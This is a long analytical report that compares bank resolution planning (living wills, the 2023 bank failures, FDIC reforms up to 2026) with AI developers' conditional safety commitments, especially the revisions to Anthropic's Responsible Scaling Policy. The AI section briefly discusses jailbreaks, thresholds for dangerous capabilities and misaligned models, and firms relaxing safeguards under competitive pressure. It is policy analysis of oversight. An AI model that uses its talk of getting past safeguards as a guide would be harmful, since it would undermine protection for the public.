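Foreign authorities present a similar difficulty. In 2024 the agencies asked the banks to list every approval they would need abroad, how to obtain it and what obstacles they might face. Knowing in advance which form to file in London, for example, could save a bank days it can't spare, but the foreign authority would still decide whether to grant the approval.

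The hardest decision to rehearse is the home government's choice of whether to arrange a rescue. A bank could pass every test, and officials could still arrange one for fear that its bankruptcy would bring down other banks. They might practise the decision in an exercise, but without falling markets or angry depositors. American officials had to make such decisions about real banks in March 2023, a few months before the eight largest groups filed the plans that examiners later tested.

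## Bank failures and the cutback of written plans, 2023–2026

The three American banks that failed in the spring of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, were regional banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. None belonged to the eight groups whose plans regulators had been testing, and none came under the 165(d) requirement. Silicon Valley Bank's parent fell below the threshold that Congress had raised in 2018, and the other two banks had no parent company. In Switzerland, Credit Suisse had a detailed plan, but the authorities arranged a takeover instead of using it. The FDIC responded in 2024 by asking insured banks for fuller plans, but in 2025, under new leadership, it began to cut them back.

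### What the failed American banks had filed

The three banks did come under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks, which the agency had suspended from 2018 to 2021. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first insured-bank plan in December 2022, about three months before it failed. First Republic had also filed one, but Signature had not.

| Bank | Insured-bank plan | Time from start of run to closure | What happened next |
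|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Filed December 2022 | About a day | The FDIC protected all depositors and sold the bank to First Citizens after about two weeks |
| Signature | None | About two days | The FDIC protected all depositors and sold most of the deposits to Flagstar after a week |
| First Republic | Filed | About seven weeks | The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed |

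The FDIC's 2012 rule required a bank to explain how customers could reach their insured deposits within one business day of its failure, or two if it did not fail on a Friday, and how the FDIC could get the most for the bank's assets. Deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and under the rule customers with more than that could still lose money. At Silicon Valley Bank, about 94 percent of deposits were uninsured.

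On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, together about four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators usually close a bank on a Friday evening so that they have the weekend to find a buyer, but they had to close this one on Friday morning. The FDIC set up a temporary bank to pay out the insured deposits and told uninsured depositors to wait. By Sunday, officials feared that uninsured customers would run from other banks too. They invoked the systemic risk exception, which releases the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest method, and protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Gould doubts that either Silicon Valley Bank or the FDIC had planned for that sequence.

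On the day, the FDIC had no willing buyer and too little time to find one. In *An Update on Reforms to the Regulatory Toolkit*, Travis Hill (2026), now the FDIC's chairman, described a hypothetical failure "loosely inspired" by these events, in which a large bank fails with almost no notice. Few banks bid for it, and their bids would cost the insurance fund a great deal. Investors from outside banking want to buy it, but they cannot get a banking charter in time. The most recent group to seek a charter for buying failed banks had waited about 22 months for permission to bid.

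The FDIC also lacked operational detail, judging by what it has since asked for. It wants banks to report their daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans, because it needs to know when it can stop or redirect payments. It also wants more information about derivatives held by banks' subsidiaries. In 2023, links between the banks' contracts and those of their subsidiaries complicated some of the FDIC's decisions, as Cleary Gottlieb explains.

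The FDIC had much longer to prepare for First Republic, which had heavy withdrawals in March but stayed open until May 1. It held an auction before closing the bank and did not need the systemic risk exception. The failure still cost the insurance fund an estimated $13 billion, because the bank's low-interest mortgages had lost much of their value. A good plan might have helped the FDIC attract more bidders, but it could not have raised the value of those mortgages.

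In December 2024 the FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the agency's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature". According to Gould, the inspector general also said that the banks' plans needed improvement, partly because of the suspension from 2018 to 2021 and because the FDIC had too few staff to review them. Gould cites this report as evidence that planning had not worked, but it also suggests that the FDIC had neglected the plans. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a poor test of what a mature plan could do, because the FDIC had held the bank's first plan for only three months.

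Gould also suggests that planning may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cites the law professor Michael Ohlrogge, who estimates that the FDIC spent at least $45 billion more than necessary on resolving banks over fifteen years, $41 billion of it because of new inefficiencies. Gould raises this link only as a worry, and the dates give it little support. Costs began rising with the 2008 financial crisis, before the FDIC required any plans, and most of the hundreds of banks that failed in the following years were far too small to have to file one.

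### Why the Swiss set aside Credit Suisse's plan

Credit Suisse is a better test of a mature plan. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had spent years preparing for the bank's failure with regulators in other countries. FINMA writes the resolution plans for Switzerland's largest banks itself, so it did not depend on Credit Suisse's own account of how the bank should fail. Like the single-point-of-entry plans of the big American banks, the plan put the losses on investors in the parent company. Under the plan, FINMA would have cancelled the existing shares and converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into new shares. The bank would have stayed open with more capital and then restructured.

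On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government announced instead that UBS, the country's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in shares. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and guaranteed part of a large emergency loan from the central bank. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, so the holders of those bonds lost their entire investment even though shareholders received UBS shares.

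FINMA maintained in its December 2023 report on the crisis that it had been ready to carry out the plan. Karin Keller-Sutter, then the finance minister, also said that winding up the bank under the plan was legally possible, but that the economic damage would have been "considerable" (quoted in Gould). No country had ever imposed losses in this way on the bondholders of such a large international bank, and Swiss officials would have been doing so a week after the American failures, when investors were already nervous.

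The plan was also designed mainly to replace lost capital, but Credit Suisse was running out of cash. The bank still met its capital requirements that March, but customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022 and were withdrawing again. Converting bonds into shares would have given it a larger cushion against losses, but customers might have kept leaving a bank with the same name. A takeover by UBS gave them an immediate reason to stay.

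The Financial Stability Board's October 2023 review judged the planning more favourably. It concluded that years of preparation had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger they preferred. On this view, the plan was useful even though nobody carried it out. Without it, if UBS had refused or asked for too much, the government might have had to choose between nationalising the bank and letting it collapse. The preparation had also given Swiss officials working relationships with regulators in London and Washington and an understanding of the group's structure.

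Preparation plausibly widened the options, but it is harder to judge whether the alternative would have worked, because the evidence comes mainly from the regulator that prepared it and the body that sets the international standards for such plans. The Board itself identified unsolved problems, including legal obstacles to converting bonds held by foreign investors and the need for a reliable public source of cash. A plan is also credible only if someone is likely to carry it out. The Swiss authorities had a finished plan, legal power to use it and enough bonds to convert, but they still preferred a state-supported merger. They will not have that choice if UBS fails, because Switzerland has no other bank large enough to buy it.

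### From strategies to quick sales

In June 2024 the FDIC adopted a stricter rule for insured-bank plans. It required the largest filers to describe a complete strategy from failure to final sale, normally using a bridge bank. The FDIC would judge whether the strategy was credible and test whether the bank could do what it had described.

Hill, then vice chairman, voted against the rule, arguing that it went "far beyond" the lessons of 2023. He had made a similar argument in April 2023, weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Cleary Gottlieb quotes him as sceptical of detailed failure scenarios that were very unlikely to happen. He expected the FDIC and potential buyers to decide how to resolve a regional bank when it failed, whatever the bank had proposed beforehand.

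Hill became acting chairman in January 2025 and began changing the rule. In April he told bankers that it reflected the "wrong lessons" from the 2023 crisis, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*. That month the FDIC waived requirements that called for speculative analysis or produced information of relatively low value, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) describes. Banks no longer had to invent a failure scenario or build their strategy around a bridge bank. The agency made these changes by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. Regulators had also used informal guidance in 2016 to add to the 165(d) requirements, so such guidance can either add requirements or remove them.

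Hill gave his reasons at a European conference in October 2025, in a speech called *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. He said the 2023 failures had shown how difficult and expensive it was to rely on a bridge bank. Customers and staff tend to leave a bank whose future is uncertain, so it loses value while the FDIC looks for a buyer. Planning for a large regional bank should therefore aim mainly to raise the chances of the best outcome, generally a sale over a single weekend, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). The FDIC would still prepare to run a failed bank for a while if it had to.

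To arrange such a sale, the FDIC must quickly show bidders what they would be buying. It puts the failed bank's loan records, contracts and accounts into a virtual data room, a secure website for bidders. In testimony to Congress, *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, Hill (2026) reported that the FDIC had begun testing whether large banks could supply accurate data in time. Hill also reported that the FDIC had withdrawn a 2009 policy that discouraged private investors from bidding, and was looking for ways to give them a banking charter quickly after a sudden failure.

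Hill did not expect better planning to stop a run like Silicon Valley Bank's, and he told bankers in March 2026 that no liquidity rule could realistically be expected to stop one either. The main rule requires large banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, but a serious run can be over much sooner. Banks also cannot sell large amounts of assets quickly enough to cover the withdrawals. Hill proposed giving banks some credit under the rule for being ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve, which he thought would probably be the only adequate source of cash.

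### The June 2026 proposal

*FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reported that the FDIC's board voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, to propose a permanent version of these changes. Banks would file every three years. The asset threshold for filing would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 current filers. Comments were due by August 31.

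The FDIC would stop asking banks for a resolution strategy, a failure scenario, an estimate of the bank's sale value and an analysis of how its failure would affect the economy. Banks would no longer have to identify which of their businesses a buyer could take separately, or report the results of their own exercises. Instead, the FDIC would ask for a map of each bank's computer systems, the processing cut-off times and the names of key staff who also work for an affiliate. A bank would describe how it relies on its affiliates from day to day, but would no longer have to explain what obstacles this reliance creates in a failure.

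The filings would be called "resolution submissions" instead of "plans". Cleary Gottlieb compares the result with the European Union's system, in which banks supply information and the authorities write the plan. The new arrangement would answer one of Gould's main objections, which is that the FDIC exists partly to resolve failed banks and should not ask a bank to tell it how. It would also remove a weakness of living wills that Feldman pointed out in 2010, when he argued that supervisors should lead the planning.

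However, the FDIC would give up much of its power over the filings. It would stop making findings about credibility and check only whether a submission met the requirements "in all material respects". It could no longer use the rule to demand a new submission or other corrections, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) explains. The proposal would end mandatory testing and delete a provision that says violations may lead to enforcement action. Directors would no longer have to approve the filing, and the public would no longer see any of it.

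The FDIC estimates that the changes would save the affected banks a combined total of about $68 million, averaged over twelve years, which looks modest beside the cost of a bank failure.

### What readiness is worth to a bank

The FDIC proposed to replace the mandatory testing with a financial reward. Banks pay regular fees, called assessments, into the fund that insures deposits. Hill announced in early June that large banks could pay less if they made themselves easier to wind down, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026). The proposal offers two discounts of 0.5 basis points (0.005 percentage points) each.

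A bank earns the first discount by filling a virtual data room within 48 hours with everything a bidder would need to see. A bank that omits any of the requested material gets no credit, and it must repeat the test every three years. A bank earns the second discount by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its main accounting records and its deposit and loan data. The FDIC would use this access to build systems that could take in the bank's data after a sudden failure.

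A bank's fee is its assessment base multiplied by its rate. The base is roughly its total assets minus its tangible equity, the part of its owners' investment that excludes items such as goodwill. For a bank with a base of $200 billion, about the size of Silicon Valley Bank, each discount is worth:

$200 billion × 0.00005 = $10 million a year

Together, the two discounts would save the bank $20 million a year. The FDIC would also cut the rate by one basis point for every large bank, whether or not it took part. The bank would therefore save $20 million a year without taking part, and $40 million if it earned both discounts. If every eligible bank earned both, large banks would save about $3.4 billion a year in total, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

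Whether this is a good bargain for the insurance fund depends on how likely the bank is to fail and how much its readiness would help. Suppose its failure would cost the fund $20 billion, and a well-stocked data room would attract better bids and reduce that cost by a tenth, or $2 billion. The fund gives up $10 million a year for the data-room test, so it breaks even if the bank has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any year. For a safer bank, or one that would have kept its data in order anyway, the fund would give up more than it could expect to save.

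The discount has some advantages over the penalties for a bad living will. Its test has a fixed deadline and a clear result, and the FDIC can withhold the discount without the Federal Reserve's agreement. The discount also gives a bank a reason to care about readiness every year, whereas the 165(d) penalties have affected only one bank, for 132 days.

But the test is voluntary. A bank with poor records can decline it and give up $10 million a year, which is not much for a bank of that size, and the FDIC would be less likely to discover the problem. The reward is also largest for the biggest banks. A bank with a base of $3 trillion would receive $150 million for passing, although very few buyers could take over a bank that large in a weekend.

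Banks that opt in would get at least four weeks' notice before the 48 hours began, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had about a day. With that notice, a bank could bring in extra staff and tidy its files, so passing would show that it can fill a data room when it has had time to prepare. Banks would receive the discount for access to systems as soon as they agreed to give it, but the FDIC expects to need four years to complete its first round of work with them. A bank with a $200 billion base could save about $40 million before the FDIC had looked at its systems, though it would have to repay the discount if it then refused access.

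Gould voted for both proposals but had doubts about the details. In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he called the discount "creative" and asked the FDIC to make the standards clear and the reward large enough to be worth the work. He also asked how the FDIC would protect the data, mentioning a breach of bank information at his own agency. Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the proposal did not discuss the cybersecurity risks of either discount.

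### The letters of May and September 2026

The reforms so far concern insured-bank plans, and the FDIC cannot rewrite the 165(d) system alone. But the two agencies' recent letters have also become milder.

On May 22, 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC published their replies to the plans of the eight largest American groups and 56 foreign ones, and reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of them. This was partly because the derivatives faults found in 2024 had been fixed, although Citigroup's older data shortcoming remained open. The law firm Moore & Van Allen, in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, observed that the agencies still emphasised what firms could do in practice, but had stopped telling them how to improve it. The agencies left the banks to examine their own readiness and adapt it as conditions changed.

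Gould abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the letters. He found them "relatively benign" and objected to the way the requirements kept growing, not to what was required of any particular bank. Regulators had first asked banks for plans, then for demonstrations that they could carry them out, and then for a system to assure that the demonstrations were sound. Gould also complained that the agencies had not defined what they would examine in the 2027 plans. In his January speech, he had suggested that banks file only every five to ten years.

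He is right that banks should know the rules in advance, but he leaves out that the derivatives tests found faults that earlier reviews had not reported. Gould doubted that more testing would add much. He wants a more capable FDIC and fewer demands on banks, while Hill still wants banks to prove that they can deliver their data.

On the day of the May vote, Hill said in a statement that the FDIC expected to discuss changes to the 165(d) process with the Federal Reserve. One aim was to remove requirements whose benefits did not justify the burden.

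The second set of letters, on September 29, covered 15 banking organisations that had filed in October 2025. The agencies told American Express that they had doubts about whether its plan was feasible, but did not formally find a deficiency, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. In the public part of its *Resolution Plan* (2025), American Express had said that its strategies would allow it to be resolved without extraordinary government support and without disrupting the country's financial stability.

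Gould voted against this letter. He argued that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without explaining them in detail or saying what would happen if it didn't, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026). The agencies could still take more severe action over the next plan, so the company might have to consider an expensive reorganisation to protect itself. Gould thought this inappropriate for a bank whose failure would not threaten the financial system. He wanted the agencies to stop applying the rule to companies below the $250 billion threshold in the statute.

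The letter is also hard to fit into the agencies' own grades. Serious doubt about a plan's feasibility seems to be at least a shortcoming, but the agencies did not call it one. American Express therefore received a warning with no formal status. A similar warning came before the 2016 rejections, so this letter could be the start of stricter treatment. But in the 2016 rejections, the agencies specified repairs and set deadlines. A vague warning is unfair to the company, as Gould says, and also gives it less reason to act.

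### Better lessons or fading memories

Supporters of the reforms say that regulators have learned what is useful in a failure. The experience of 2023 supports much of this. The FDIC could not have learned what to do on the morning of March 10 from a failure scenario written in advance, but better data might have brought in more bidders by Sunday. Several of the new questions come directly from problems the FDIC had that spring. Hill also held his view of long written plans within weeks of the failures, so it cannot be the result of forgetting what happened.

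Critics can point out that scrutiny tends to weaken as a crisis recedes. Congress raised the threshold for living wills ten years after Lehman failed, and the FDIC suspended the insured-bank plans the same year. The FDIC expanded the plans after the failures of 2023, but the law firm Freshfields, in *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026), describes the current proposal as a sharp cut to that expansion. The FDIC has also excused every bank from filing an insured-bank plan in 2027 while it finishes the new rule, although its inspector general had named an earlier pause as one reason the plans were not good enough. The international Financial Stability Board, by contrast, reaffirmed its support for resolution planning at about the time Gould was calling for less of it, according to Patomak Global Partners' *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

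But fading memory does not explain the timing very well. Less than a year passed between the 2024 rule and the first waivers, and the main change in that time was a new administration. Gould says that the scope of insured-bank plans has "fluctuated from one administration to the next". The officials now in charge had opposed much of the system before they took over and would probably have cut it whatever the public remembered.

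The argument that the FDIC had learned better lessons is strongest for the cuts to what banks must write, but it doesn't explain why the agency would also give up its means of dealing with a bank that isn't ready. The FDIC could have dropped the failure scenarios and still required every large bank to pass the 48-hour test, published the results and ordered repairs at banks that failed the test. Instead it proposed to make the test optional and end the public filings. If the banks with the worst data opt out, the FDIC may not learn how bad the data are until it needs the data to sell a failed bank.

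## AI companies write and revise conditional commitments, 2023–2026

Bank regulators told banks what a living will had to contain and could reject one that fell short. The first AI companies to publish safety frameworks had no such instructions and could rewrite their frameworks when they chose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Many readers took it as a binding promise to stop work if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

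### The promise to pause

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on how dangerous a model's abilities were, and the safeguards each level would require. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The company later described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

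Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, which made the pause look firmer than it was.

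Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had worked with the evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop and promote policies of this kind. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he made the general case for what he called if-then commitments. People disagree about whether AI will ever be able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, but they may still agree on what a company should do if it can. A conditional commitment requires little of a company if the danger never arrives, and it gives the company a reason to prepare in case it does. Under Karnofsky's formula, the company would hold back the model until the safeguards were ready.

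Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The whole group had formally committed to pause under those conditions, but each company chose its own thresholds and the agreement contained no penalties.

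### Early revisions and outside criticism

Anthropic soon found parts of its policy hard to follow. In a public log of its revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The tests in one area were not designed to establish a required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that these lapses posed little risk to safety. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months and removed the fixed margin.

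The same revision required Anthropic staff to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. That is a fair objection, but an outsider can check a test result much more easily than an argument built on evidence the company holds.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the next level of protection, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and put the standard into effect the same month. The company said the main biological threat was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a "jailbreak", a way of talking a model past its safeguards, than from an employee stealing the model. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, later wrote that stopping such employees would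 have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic still relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made a more basic criticism in 2024. They argued that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because someone with a better prompt or better tools may succeed where the testers failed. Tests also cannot reliably predict what the next model will do. The condition in an if-then commitment could therefore be met without the company noticing.

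Defenders have a partial answer: companies can act before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, without waiting for proof that it was high. Karnofsky argues that these policies can be useful without being airtight. He says the policy made resistance to jailbreaks a shared goal for departments that would otherwise have had other priorities, and that this made Anthropic's models harder to misuse. This works best when the safeguards don't demand much of the company. When the required response is to stop development, a company has a much stronger reason to insist that its evidence is not yet good enough.

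Most frameworks were also vague about when a company would pause development. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from established practice in other safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

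The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and weights, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent in the study, so companies could have improved a great deal just by borrowing from each other.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic removed the language that had implied a pause. It also used a side-by-side table to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

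The difference is clearest for AI that could greatly accelerate research, including AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. This would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's own plan lists ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Because the plan consists mostly of work to undertake rather than results to achieve, Anthropic could complete it and still not be secure enough by its own recommendation.

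Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, whatever its rivals did, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. As Williams and Freund point out, the rewrite weakened promises about future safeguards but left current safeguards in place.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a single, higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace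 of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. The first, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, states whether it has crossed a threshold, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

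Outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies judge whether the public version omits such information. When review is required, a reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic reads a nearly complete version and publishes its opinion. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

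The second document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company will grade its own progress and try to avoid lowering a goal just because it missed it. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its "bug bounty" programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The goal had a date and a standard of comparison, so it is easier to check than many of the old promises, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Another early goal was only to launch a set of security projects, so meeting it would show little about whether the projects will succeed.

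### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so one company's pause may achieve little. If only the careful companies pause, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

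Every company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Any of them can truthfully say that if it stopped alone, four of the five points would remain. If all five reason this way, none of them stops and the public bears the full risk. Anthropic tries to limit its own use of this argument. If it relies heavily on the claim that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report needs approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors.

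Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different main reason for it. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 because he thought the old policy was distorting the company's work. Its higher thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, which he did not think Anthropic could achieve within about two years unless it stopped development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold would therefore have greatly damaged the company. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

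He also thought a pause by one company alone would probably fail as a warning. A company may no longer be able to show that its model is safe, yet still be unable to convince others that it is dangerous. If it paused then, he expected others to dismiss it as alarmist while competitors moved ahead. He doubted that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would. He expected the pressure to meet the new goals to come from embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews.

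Karnofsky's account of the pressure is persuasive because it reflects badly on his employer, but it supports more than one remedy. If a company has strong reasons to find its own models harmless, one remedy could be to have someone else decide whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually judge every leading developer's safety arguments. In the meantime, Anthropic left the decision with its own executives and reduced the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

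Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models the public cannot use. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to intervene, and they doubted that a report admitting the risk would have the same effect.

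They also warned that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made some promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. The need for collective action is not a strong reason to reject these suggestions, since a board vote would not let a careless rival take the lead.

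### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in April 2026, and again in May and July. Some changes strengthened oversight. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, the company reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, because some information was highly sensitive.

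The higher biological threshold changed too. In February, it covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since May, it has covered AI that can replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new definition is more precise. It requires less severe harm but apparently a more capable model, since a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace those experts.

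The research threshold took three attempts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company's AI crosses it in either of two ways. It could replace the entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The policy illustrates "double" with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient:

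3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale in a normal year

9 × 9 = 81 times at double the rate

The second year's growth multiplies the first's, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not 18-fold. In July Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The test would be even harder for an outsider to apply, because it requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, largely from data that only the company has.

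The most recent texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how much they require. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, with Google's later changes where noted.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it defines a threshold | Descriptions of what a model could do in biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misaligned models; lower "tracked" tiers added by September 2026 |
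| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Existing safeguards continue, and the company carries out its planned work and reports the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A written safety case before release, and recommended levels of security |
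| How the text changes | The board approves changes after consulting the Trust; the company publishes them with a log | The company revises it; a rewrite was under way in August 2026 | The company revises it as its understanding of the risks develops |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to apply its Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes that level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework as the model approached the threshold, so OpenAI judged the model while it was rewriting the rules.

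It is also unclear how much of the staff behind OpenAI's decisions remains. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed. None of the three companies lets an outsider make the final decision on whether a threshold has been reached.

Google has added requirements below its existing thresholds. It introduced the tracked tiers for weapons and misaligned models, and raised the security level to "2+" for three types of dangerous capability (Rijo, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the critical levels and what appear to be the new tiers in separate sections. An earlier warning tier gives a company time to prepare, much as a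 bank's early triggers are supposed to alert its directors before the bank runs short of money.

### What happens when rivals do less

All three companies have a way to take account of competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google began to describe some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's rewrite a year later brought it closer to Google's position.

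Before 2026, Anthropic's own clause allowed it to lower its strong safeguards if rivals did less. The company now makes weaker promises but commits to doing more in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model above the research threshold, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained their risks, it will delay until it matches them. It will also make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

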